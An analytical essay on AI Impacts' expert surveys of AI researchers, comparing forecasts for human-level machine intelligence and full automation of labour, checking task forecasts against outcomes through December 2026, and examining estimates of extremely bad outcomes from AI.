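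Besides widening the pool of researchers, the team changed the order and flow of the questions and offered every participant $50, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). These changes could have moved the date a little, but they are unlikely to account for a shift of twelve years in both framings.

The 2023 survey also allows a rough check on the forecast without asking respondents for a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in 5 years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. The projection is for an easier target, though, because matching people at the tasks studied in one research area requires much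 less than doing every task better and more cheaply than they can.

The two surveys don't show how much of the change came from better AI systems and how much from the public argument that followed ChatGPT. The 2022 survey's date of 2059 was more than a decade later than the expert forecast in autumn 2023.

### Expert timelines in 2026

The 2024 wave is still unpublished, so there is no newer published date for HLMI from the same questions. The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

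The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's answers to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

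Unlike the HLMI dates, these dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so an unconditional 50% date would fall somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the result is close to the 2022 survey's date of 2059 and about a decade later than the 2023 survey's 2047.

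The panel's target is easier than HLMI in most respects. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. HLMI includes physical work, allows no exceptions and must be cheaper than people. The panel gave a later date for an easier target, so it looks more cautious than the researchers of 2023. The difference may come partly from who is on the panel and partly from the requirement that most members agree, since AGI could exist for years before sceptics accept that it does.

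The panel's shorter-range forecasts have tended to be too slow. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. These underestimates are a reason to suspect that a date of 2050 is too late, but they don't prove it, because a system can do well on programming problems long before it can do 90% of the work in every office job.

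Some forecasters now expect major milestones far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. In August, the most bullish member of the group had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Such a system would still fall short of HLMI, which must also do physical tasks, such as folding laundry and wiring a house, more cheaply than people do.

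## The forecast for the automation of every occupation

Some respondents in 2022 estimated when machines could take over every occupation, which the survey calls full automation of labour (FAOL). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of FAOL by 2164. That is about a century later than the date other respondents gave for machines that can do every task, and also later than the equivalent forecast from 2016.

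### How respondents reached the question

AI Impacts first asked this group when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become fully automatable. Respondents then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. After these questions, they read the definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) and said when they expected it. The respondents who were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went straight from the definition to the forecast.

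Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents named in 2023 into the categories of O\*NET, a database of occupations. The largest category, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, which is also the closest to the respondents' own work. Science had 77 answers, healthcare 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media 39.

The question about all occupations comes after questions about particular ones, so a consistent person's earlier answers limit their later one. For example, someone who has just given mathematicians a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 100 years can't consistently give all occupations together a 50% chance within 60 years.

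### Later in 2022, then much earlier in 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Date of a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Date of a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 122 | 142 | 93 |
| Years between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL | 77 | 104 | 69 |

The date from the 2016 survey often appears as 2136, including in the main text of the journal paper on the later surveys. That paper's appendix gives 2138, which matches the 122 years reported in the original paper by Grace and colleagues. The 2136 date probably comes from the original paper's abstract, which rounds 122 years to 120.

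With either figure, the forecast moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022. In 2022, the year 2138 was 116 years away, but the combined answer was 142 years. The 10% date also moved later, from 20 years away in 2016 to 28 years away in 2022. The answers about occupations in this period therefore don't fit the usual account that AI researchers' timelines have kept getting shorter. The date for HLMI did move earlier, but only by one or two years.

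The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date, though, because the combined curve rises so slowly. The 2022 curve takes 114 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about a third of a percentage point per year. At that rate, a shift of 26 years means a change of only nine or ten points in the average probability. Adamczewski also found that opinion was polarised in the 2023 data, with many people putting the chance of FAOL by 2100 near zero and many others putting it near 100%. If answers were split like that in 2016 and 2022, samples of 97 and 202 people could differ by up to about 12 points through sampling error alone. The move to a later date may therefore be chance, although forecasts for most single tasks also moved later over the same years, which is some reason to think it was real.

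The shift in the other direction, between 2022 and 2023, has stronger support. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who answered in years and found that a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times. After they excluded the most extreme answers, the average number of years until a 50% chance of every occupation being automated was 38 lower in 2023, with an error range of 13 to 62.

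### The four occupations

Three of the four occupations had later dates in 2022 than in 2016. The exception was AI researcher.

| Occupation | 50% date in 2016 | 2022 date compared with 2016 | Fall in years until a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Later | None |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later | 3 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later | 6 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Earlier | 22 |

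The last column includes only people who gave numbers of years, and again excludes the most extreme answers. The regional dates for the occupation of AI researcher come from small groups who had studied in Europe, Asia or North America.

Grace and colleagues show the 2022 dates on a chart without printing the numbers, so it is hard to tell how far each date moved. A date can move later even if researchers don't think the job has become harder to automate. In 2016, respondents expected truck driving to be automated in 11 years, or by 2027. If respondents in 2022 had also said 11 years, the date would have moved to 2033. But for full automation of labor (FAOL), the expected wait itself grew by 20 years.

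By 2022, researchers had moved their forecasts for the automation of driving, selling and surgery later and the forecast for their own profession earlier, though they still expected it to be automated after the other three. In both 2016 and 2023, the combined forecast date for automating AI research was later than the date for HLMI. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do AI research.

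### Why every occupation comes after every task

FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The wording makes a later forecast for FAOL even more puzzling, because HLMI requires the machines to exist, while FAOL requires only that people could build them. The definition of FAOL also treats each occupation as a single task, since the machines must "carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

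The gap was already present in the 2023 answers before curve-fitting. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median for FAOL was 70 years. The gap also appeared in both regions compared in 2016, at about 74 years among people who had studied in Asia and 95 among those who had studied in North America.

Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But random assignment made the groups alike, so something about the questions must explain most of the difference in their answers. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what it was. Their 2024 preprint lists more possible explanations than the journal version, and the published answers are enough to test some of them.

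Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. FAOL respondents could therefore allow for wars and economic collapse, which would make their dates later, but this can explain at most a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. In 2023 the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the missing condition were the only reason for the gap, respondents would have to expect about a 93% chance of a disruption that prevented full automation within those 20 years. The 2016 medians, 10% and 0.01%, would require a 99.9% chance. A more ordinary expectation, such as a 20% chance of a serious disruption, would lower the 30% only to 24%.

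Respondents who have just named the hardest job they can think of may take the word "every" more seriously. The 2016 answers fit this. Among people who gave numbers of years, the median for the hard occupation was 100 years, and the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 90 according to AI Impacts and 100 according to the original paper. The two forecasts also moved together between 2022 and 2023, FAOL by 38 years and the hard occupation by 32.

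But respondents were already more cautious when they gave their estimates for AI researchers, which came before the request to name a hard occupation. In 2016 the median chance that AI researchers would be automatable within 50 years was 10%, while the HLMI group gave a 30% chance of machines doing every task within only 40 years. Among people who gave years instead of probabilities, the medians were 40 years for HLMI, 50 for AI researchers and 90 or 100 for FAOL, so most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL in that group appeared after the question about AI researchers.

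If this explanation is right, the FAOL forecast may be the more careful one. If ten occupations each had an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2060, the chance that all ten would be is about one in a thousand. Real occupations are not independent, since one breakthrough could automate many of them, but the last occupation to become automatable must still come later than a typical one. The same reasoning applies to tasks, and the HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest task.

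Working through any list of real jobs first might make people more cautious, even if they aren't asked to name the hardest one to automate. Someone who pictures a surgeon dealing with unexpected bleeding has a concrete obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract. The existing data can't show whether this happens, because AI Impacts asked about the same four occupations before FAOL in all three waves and never asked about them before HLMI.

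From testing the questions, Grace and her co-authors thought people might picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This can't fully explain the gap between the two forecasts. AI research involves little physical work, yet respondents expected it to be automated after HLMI arrived, and the occupations they expected to last longest were mostly in computing and science.

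Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. They should then have given late dates for every occupation, since companies take years to replace trucks and hospitals are slow to change. But the combined forecast in 2016 gave only 11 years for truck drivers and 15 for retail salespeople, so most respondents probably didn't misread the question this way.

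A better-supported possibility is that researchers think of an occupation as more than its main tasks. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of being able, within 19 years, to carry out a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. They put HLMI 24 years away and the automation of AI researchers later still. They may have been thinking of the rest of the job, such as choosing which questions to study and supervising students. The comparison is imperfect because the question about the study did not require AI to do the work more cheaply than a person.

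Some readers reject one of the dates. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition* (2024) that the contrast "makes no sense" and that researchers were probably thinking more clearly about HLMI. He is right that the two dates can't both be good forecasts if the definitions mean what they appear to mean. But the earlier date, for HLMI, may not deserve more trust, since the people who gave the later one had just thought about five particular jobs. Perhaps neither group had a settled view, and each formed one in response to the question.

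### What would separate the explanations

AI Impacts could find out by changing one feature of the questionnaire at a time and assigning the versions at random.

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Add the condition about undisrupted science to the FAOL question | FAOL moves much earlier, so people had been allowing for disruption |
| Ask about FAOL with no occupations before it | FAOL moves much earlier, so the examples had made people cautious |
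| Keep the four occupations but don't ask for a hard one | FAOL moves much earlier, so naming a hard job was what mattered |
| Ask people to name a very hard task before they forecast HLMI | HLMI moves much later, so people had overlooked the hardest tasks |
| Describe the same job to some people as a task and to others as an occupation | The occupation gets a later date, so the words mean different things to people |

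The last experiment would be easy to set up. One of the survey's 32 tasks is to provide telephone banking services as well as human operators can, which nearly describes an occupation. Half of the respondents could instead estimate when the occupation "telephone banking operator" will become fully automatable, with the same conditions on cost and feasibility.

Asking the same people for both dates and pointing out any conflict would also help. If most of them then moved their FAOL date earlier, the HLMI date would look like the better guide to what they believe. If they defended the gap, their reasons would show what they think an occupation includes. AI Impacts may already have some evidence of this kind, because it invited respondents to comment on how they had interpreted each set of questions.

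### The date left out of the headline

When Grace announced the first results in August 2022, she gave only the HLMI date of 2059. She wrote that the figure was "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL, which had produced much later estimates in 2016. On its results page, AI Impacts said it had not yet analysed those answers, so the published figure was probably lower than an overall estimate would be. The page showed the answers of people who had given percentages for each occupation, but no combined date.

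Grace was open about the omission, and wrote the post only a day after the survey closed, so it couldn't include everything. The 2164 date first appeared 17 months later, in the January 2024 preprint. That preprint also contained the 2023 forecast of 2116, so 2164 was already out of date when readers first saw it.

The omission affected both the date and the apparent trend. If AI Impacts had pooled the two questions with equal weight, as Adamczewski later did for 2023, the date would have fallen between 2060 and 2164. It would probably have been later than a pooled date for 2016, because the FAOL date had become more than 25 years later and the HLMI date at most two years earlier.

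Publishing both dates at once might not have changed what people quoted. The 2024 preprint gave both in its abstract, but all but one of the academic works in Adamczewski's small sample that quoted either date gave only the HLMI date.

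## The forecasts for single tasks, and how they have turned out

The 2022 survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL are still decades away, but its forecasts for 32 narrower tasks are easier to check. The median respondent expected AI to manage all but one of these tasks within ten years. As of December 2026, several have clear outcomes, and in those cases AI has usually succeeded earlier than respondents expected.

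### The questions and the available dates

The tasks cover translation, vision, games, robotics, mathematics, writing and music. One is to "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and another is to "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Some have several conditions. For the task on mathematical theorems, a system must come up with the theorems and also prove them "routinely and autonomously", at a standard that top journals would publish.

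AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but if nobody has done it, the labs may not have tried. It is therefore much easier to show from public events that a forecast was too late than that it was too early.

Grace and colleagues give the combined 2022 dates only as points on a chart, as they do for the occupations. The blogger Scott Alexander listed the median answers for each task in 2016 and 2022 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, apparently using only answers from people in the fixed-probabilities framing. Each 2022 median probably rests on about 35 answers, and each 2016 median on 12 to 26.

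These medians can differ from the combined forecasts. For a high-school history essay, Alexander gives a median of 2023 from the 2016 survey, but the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published was 2026. For publishable theorems, the median (2066) is later than the combined forecast (2059).

### Later dates in 2022

In their journal paper, Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 task forecasts moved later after 2016 and three moved earlier. They describe the 18 as the tasks "asked in 2016", but the 2016 survey asked about all 32. The 18 are almost certainly the tasks on the main chart in the 2016 paper, which its authors chose because a short label could describe them accurately. Alexander's dates for those 18 tasks also show 15 moving later and three moving earlier between 2016 and 2022.

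The three tasks in the chart whose forecasts moved earlier were publishable theorems (from 2066 to 2037), the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates (from 2051 to 2027) and a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list (from 2046 to 2032). Of the 14 tasks outside the chart, 12 moved later and two moved earlier, for a total of 27 later and five earlier.

Most of the forecasts that moved to a later date still implied a shorter wait from the time of the survey. For eight tasks, including transcribing speech and assembling Lego, the median wait fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, which moved the date from 2026 to 2027. The expected wait grew for only two of the 32 tasks, playing poker and learning Go from about as many games as a human plays.

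### Why the dates moved

AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including any that AI had already done, which may have misled respondents. Someone who saw poker on a list of future achievements might have assumed it meant something harder than what Pluribus did in 2019. The forecast date for poker did move later by more than any other, from 2019 to 2027.

According to Alexander, AI had done two more tasks before the survey opened: sorting unfamiliar images into classes and writing simple Python code. The forecast date for image sorting moved four and a half years later, while the date for Python moved one year earlier. The median shift for all 32 tasks was three years later. It is still three years without these two tasks and poker, so they don't explain the overall shift. Alexander also found that ChatGPT did five other tasks within four months of the survey's close. AI had not yet done these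 when people answered, but the median forecasts still put them four to ten years away.

Six of the task descriptions cite AI systems from 2015 or 2016, and these old examples may have made people more cautious. For example, the Go description mentions that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. The forecast dates for these six tasks moved later by a median of 4.5 years, compared with 2.5 years for the other 26. The difference is consistent with the old examples having an effect, but six tasks are too few to establish it.

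The sample had changed too. According to Alexander, only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The forecast date for HLMI moved slightly earlier, which suggests that the new respondents weren't more cautious about everything, but they may have been more cautious about these tasks in particular.

Alexander thinks people choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He compares this to "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the six years expected if respondents had repeated their old waits and the zero expected if they had kept their old dates. The answers also look like rough guesses, since 16 of the 32 medians in 2022 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten.

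This drift partly reversed in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the combined forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Among people who answered in years, the expected wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven tasks, though one or two of 32 such tests would give a significant result by chance. The largest drop was about six years, for writing a best-seller. The expected wait for publishable theorems hardly changed.

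### Early attempts to score the forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) rated the respondents' forecasts favorably. He judged that AI had publicly done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a plausible range of seven to 15, and that respondents had expected about nine.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always giving 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts from 2016 scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks raised it to 0.31, so respondents had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first.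 AI had advanced faster than they forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Alexander also thought the 2016 forecasts were good, with six tasks arriving earlier than expected and six later. He was especially impressed that respondents had forecast 2023 for the history essay, the year he judged that AI achieved it. The combined forecast was 2026, however, which makes that success look less remarkable.

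He was much harsher about the 2022 forecasts. He counted nine tasks that AI had achieved earlier than forecast and none that it had achieved later. But no task could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.

Alexander's better evidence is that eight of the nine tasks were achieved before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Well-calibrated forecasts for 32 tasks should produce about three such surprises. However, ChatGPT was responsible for several of the eight, so they were not all independent. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved and the order in which they were.

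### Eight tasks in December 2026

More of the tasks now have outcomes. The dates in the second column are Alexander's medians for 2022.

| Task | 2022 date | First good evidence | AI compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker at World Series level | 2027 | July 2019 | Done before the survey |
| Simple Python code | 2025 | 2021 | Done before the survey |
| High-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 | Two years early |
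| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2027 | November 2025 | One or two years early |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km | 2032 | April 2026 | About six years early |
| Publishable theorems | 2037 | October and November 2026 | About 11 years early, on a slightly generous reading |
| Song that passes as a known artist's | 2027 | No test that fits the wording | Undecided |
| Folding laundry | 2027 | No clear evidence of both quality and speed | Undecided |

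**Poker.** Pluribus started every hand with a fresh stack of chips, whereas tournament players must adapt as their stacks grow and shrink. Alexander's three judges still accepted Pluribus, which was reasonable because the laboratory only needed to be able to do the task within a year.

In the Python task, the system is supposed to receive only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. Quicksort appeared many times in the training data of 2021 models, so they could reproduce it without working it out from the examples. A strict judge might therefore say the task was achieved later than 2021, but models were writing much harder programs by 2025.

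For the essay task, an AI must write an essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text. The question respondents saw did not mention detectors of AI writing, so the essay does not have to fool them.

**Putnam.** The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen them. But AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, so AI probably doesn't need to have seen the questions to do well.

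**Running.** In April 2026, the Associated Press reported that a two-legged robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, had run a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, while the fastest people need more than twelve and a half. It did not race elite runners over 5 km, but the task only has to be feasible.

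**Theorems.** OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026, according to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026). The forecast requires AI to generate the theorems as well as prove them, which is the hardest condition to judge. Proving a famous conjecture doesn't meet this condition, because a person has already stated the theorem.

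A better example is the result that Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result establishes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. The question was old, but many researchers had expected a different answer, so both the theorem and the proof were new. A judge who insists that AI must also choose the question could still decide that the task has not been achieved.

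Respondents in 2023 were no more accurate on mathematics. Grace and colleagues reported in their preprint that the combined forecast for AI proving publishable theorems was 22 years, or 2045. The forecast was 27 years for a new task, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems without further human input. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

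**Song.** The task is to produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist. The streaming company Deezer reported in November 2025 that 97% of 9,000 people had failed to tell AI-made music from human music. But the participants were ordinary listeners, and the songs did not imitate a particular artist.

**Laundry.** In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, but it worked more slowly than a practised person. Alexander's table shortens this task to folding "as well as the best humans", which sets a higher standard of quality than the questionnaire does but omits its speed requirement. A robot that folded perfectly but took five minutes per shirt would fail the task as the questionnaire defines it.

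AI did all six tasks with a result earlier than forecast, but this overstates how one-sided the errors were. Most of the 2022 dates are 2027 or later, so AI could have done those tasks early by now but could not yet be late. Only six of the 32 median dates had passed by December 2026. By Alexander's grading, AI had done four of those six tasks early: writing the essay, writing the Python code, sorting unfamiliar images and answering simple factual questions. The other two were beating the best players at the video games StarCraft II and Angry Birds, and AI had done neither when he wrote in 2023. The survey's respondents had expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it did any other task on the list.

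The clearest pattern is that respondents in 2022 expected milestones in writing, code and mathematics to come later than they did. Forecasts about games are harder to judge, because a leading lab might be able to beat the best Angry Birds players within a year but have no reason to try. The robotics results are mixed. Robots ran on a road much sooner than expected, but none has clearly handled soft clothes at a shop worker's speed, a task already more than five years behind the 2016 forecast.

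### Why this says little about the HLMI date

The 2059 date for HLMI may also be too late, but the tasks with results so far are weak evidence of that, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task. If AI mastered 99 tasks out of 100 ten years ahead of the forecasts and the last one ten years behind, HLMI could still arrive later than forecast. The slow tasks matter most for HLMI, and those have no results yet.

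The early successes also have a common cause, the rapid progress of large language models on essays, factual questions, code and mathematics. Each success is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were unrelated. The same models may help much less with physical work.

A good or bad record over a few years is also not a reliable guide to the next few. In early 2023, the 2016 forecasts looked accurate but the 2022 forecasts already looked poor, even though the same kind of researchers had answered the same questions. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

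The forecast for when AI would prove publishable theorems comes closest to a test of a long-range forecast. The median respondent in 2022 expected it to take 15 years, and it took about four. Researchers can therefore be badly wrong about when AI will manage a hard intellectual task, which is a reason to give early HLMI dates more weight than the 2022 respondents did. But this is a single task that needs no robot, so it can't show how long the physical part of HLMI will take.

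## The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The survey's best-known result does not depend on when HLMI arrives, because the survey asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to say how good or bad it would be for humanity.

### The question

Respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of overall impact on humanity "in the long run": extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey gave examples only for "extremely good" (rapid growth in human flourishing) and "extremely bad" (human extinction).

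Every answer is conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall chance of that outcome at 6%. The answers also leave out harm from weaker systems. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus in 2030, long before HLMI, has no obvious place to record that fear.

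The question sets no deadline, so an answer of 10% doesn't mean a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome by 2050, or even this century. For example, a respondent could expect HLMI in 2060 and people to slowly lose control of their affairs over the next two centuries, and put that future in the worst category.

The questionnaire gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome but does not define the term. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, and where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins, so two people who expect the same future could give different answers. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations in its FAQ, and adds that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. The two extinction questions added in 2022 had median answers of 5% and 10%. Grace (2023)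 guesses from these that much of the "extremely bad" category does refer to disasters on the scale of extinction.

### The answers in 2022

The 559 people who answered in 2022 put more probability on good outcomes than on bad ones, as respondents had in 2016 and 2019.

| | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
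| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The 2022 means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians add up to only 60%. Three hypothetical respondents and three categories are enough to show why:

| | Good | Neutral | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
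| First respondent | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second respondent | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third respondent | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each person strongly expects a different outcome, so every 80% is the highest number in its column and isn't reflected in the median. Something similar happened in the survey, where many people put most of their probability in one or two categories. The five medians therefore don't describe a typical researcher's views, and nobody could have given them as an answer.

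The mean for the worst category is nearly three times the median because a small group gave very high answers. In the data that Grace published, 9% of respondents, about 50 of the 559, gave it a probability of at least 50%. Their answers must account for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean.

### Why 5% and 48% are both correct

The median answer was 5%, even though 48% of the 559 respondents gave 10% or more. About 140 (25%) gave zero, roughly 150 gave more than zero but less than 10%, and about 268 gave 10% or more. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the 280th, which is near the top of the middle group.

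People mostly answer questions like this in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If a dozen respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Grace noted in her first post on the results that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, and suggested this might explain why the two extinction questions, which went to different people, had different medians.

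The 48% is less fragile, but it is subject to sampling error. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.48 and *n* = 559, the margin is about 4.1 percentage points. If the respondents were a random sample, the share among all researchers in the population would probably be between 44% and 52%. That range includes 50%, so the median for the whole population could easily have been 10%. The margin doesn't allow for non-response bias.

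Nine percent of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not, giving it a chance of 50% or more. Grace warned that the median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome. The 48% also includes people who think it unlikely, since someone who gives it a 10% chance thinks the chance of avoiding it is 90%.

Some of the 25% who answered 0% probably thought such an outcome was very unlikely rather than impossible, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may well write 0%. Replacing their zeros with values like 0.1% would leave the median unchanged and hardly move the mean.

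A more serious objection is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other participants' by a factor of nearly a million.

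Grace replies in the FAQ that someone who means one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. She also doubts that the many people who gave 10% or 50% all meant a tiny chance. This is a good defence of the 48%, because 10% is far from the smallest whole numbers. It is weaker evidence that people hold these views firmly, since researchers might also give much lower numbers after seeing the lightning example. Their mathematical training may protect them from such a large effect, but the 2022 survey used only one format, so its data can't show whether it does.

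### Who was responsible for the rise since 2016

The median for the worst category was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Grace's 2023 post shows each respondent's five answers as a thin column, with the columns ordered from the least to the most worried respondent. This helps readers see whether everyone became slightly more worried or a few people became much more worried.

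She found it most notable that the share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance had tripled, from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Even if only 200 people had answered the question in 2016, the margin of error on that change would be less than four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If this group's members gave 65% on average in both years, the group's growth would explain roughly 3.5 of the five points by which the mean rose, and the average among everyone else would have risen from about 7% to 9%. On that assumption, most of the rise came from growth in a small minority with very high estimates, while the rest of the field became only slightly more worried.

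The rise may not reflect people changing their minds, because most of the 2022 respondents were new to the survey. If newcomers to the field had caused it, people with few years of experience should have given higher answers than veterans. A commenter on Grace's post informally checked the public data and found no clear relation between experience and answers. The same commenter found high estimates somewhat more often among people who had studied in North America.

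The median chance of an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20% to 10%, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. Round numbers probably exaggerate the change in the median here too, because a small shift in opinion can move it from one popular answer to the next. The means for the five categories are a steadier measure. Between 2016 and 2022, the mean probability respondents gave to the two good categories combined fell from 57% to 50%, while the figure for the two bad ones rose from 23% to 31%.

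In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues combined the five answers into a single score by counting an extremely good outcome as 2, an on-balance good one as 1, a neutral one as 0, and the bad ones as −1 and −2, and weighting each by its probability. The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. The same calculation with the 2022 means gives 0.29, so researchers were still optimistic on this scale, but only about half as much as before. The scale is questionable because it counts extinction as only twice as bad as an outcome that is somewhat bad on balance. If extinction were counted as −100 instead, the same answers would give a strongly negative score in all three years.

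The 2019 survey also had the lowest median for an extremely bad outcome, 2%, from 373 people. The easier definition of human-level AI that most of them had read probably doesn't explain this, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in average score between those people and the small panel who had read the original definition. Chance could explain part of the gap, because a small change in the answers can move the median between 2% and 5%.

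### The lower figure in 2023

AI Impacts asked the outcome question again in October 2023, and 2,704 people answered. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, the same as in 2016. The median was still 5%, and this time a small shift in answers would not have changed it, because 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%.

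The median was also 5% in every group that Grace and colleagues compared, including people in industry, people in universities, and people who had studied in Asia or North America. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, ten percentage points lower than among all respondents.

In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst category of outcome. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This 48% has a lower threshold than the 2022 figure and covers only part of the sample, though the two are easy to confuse.

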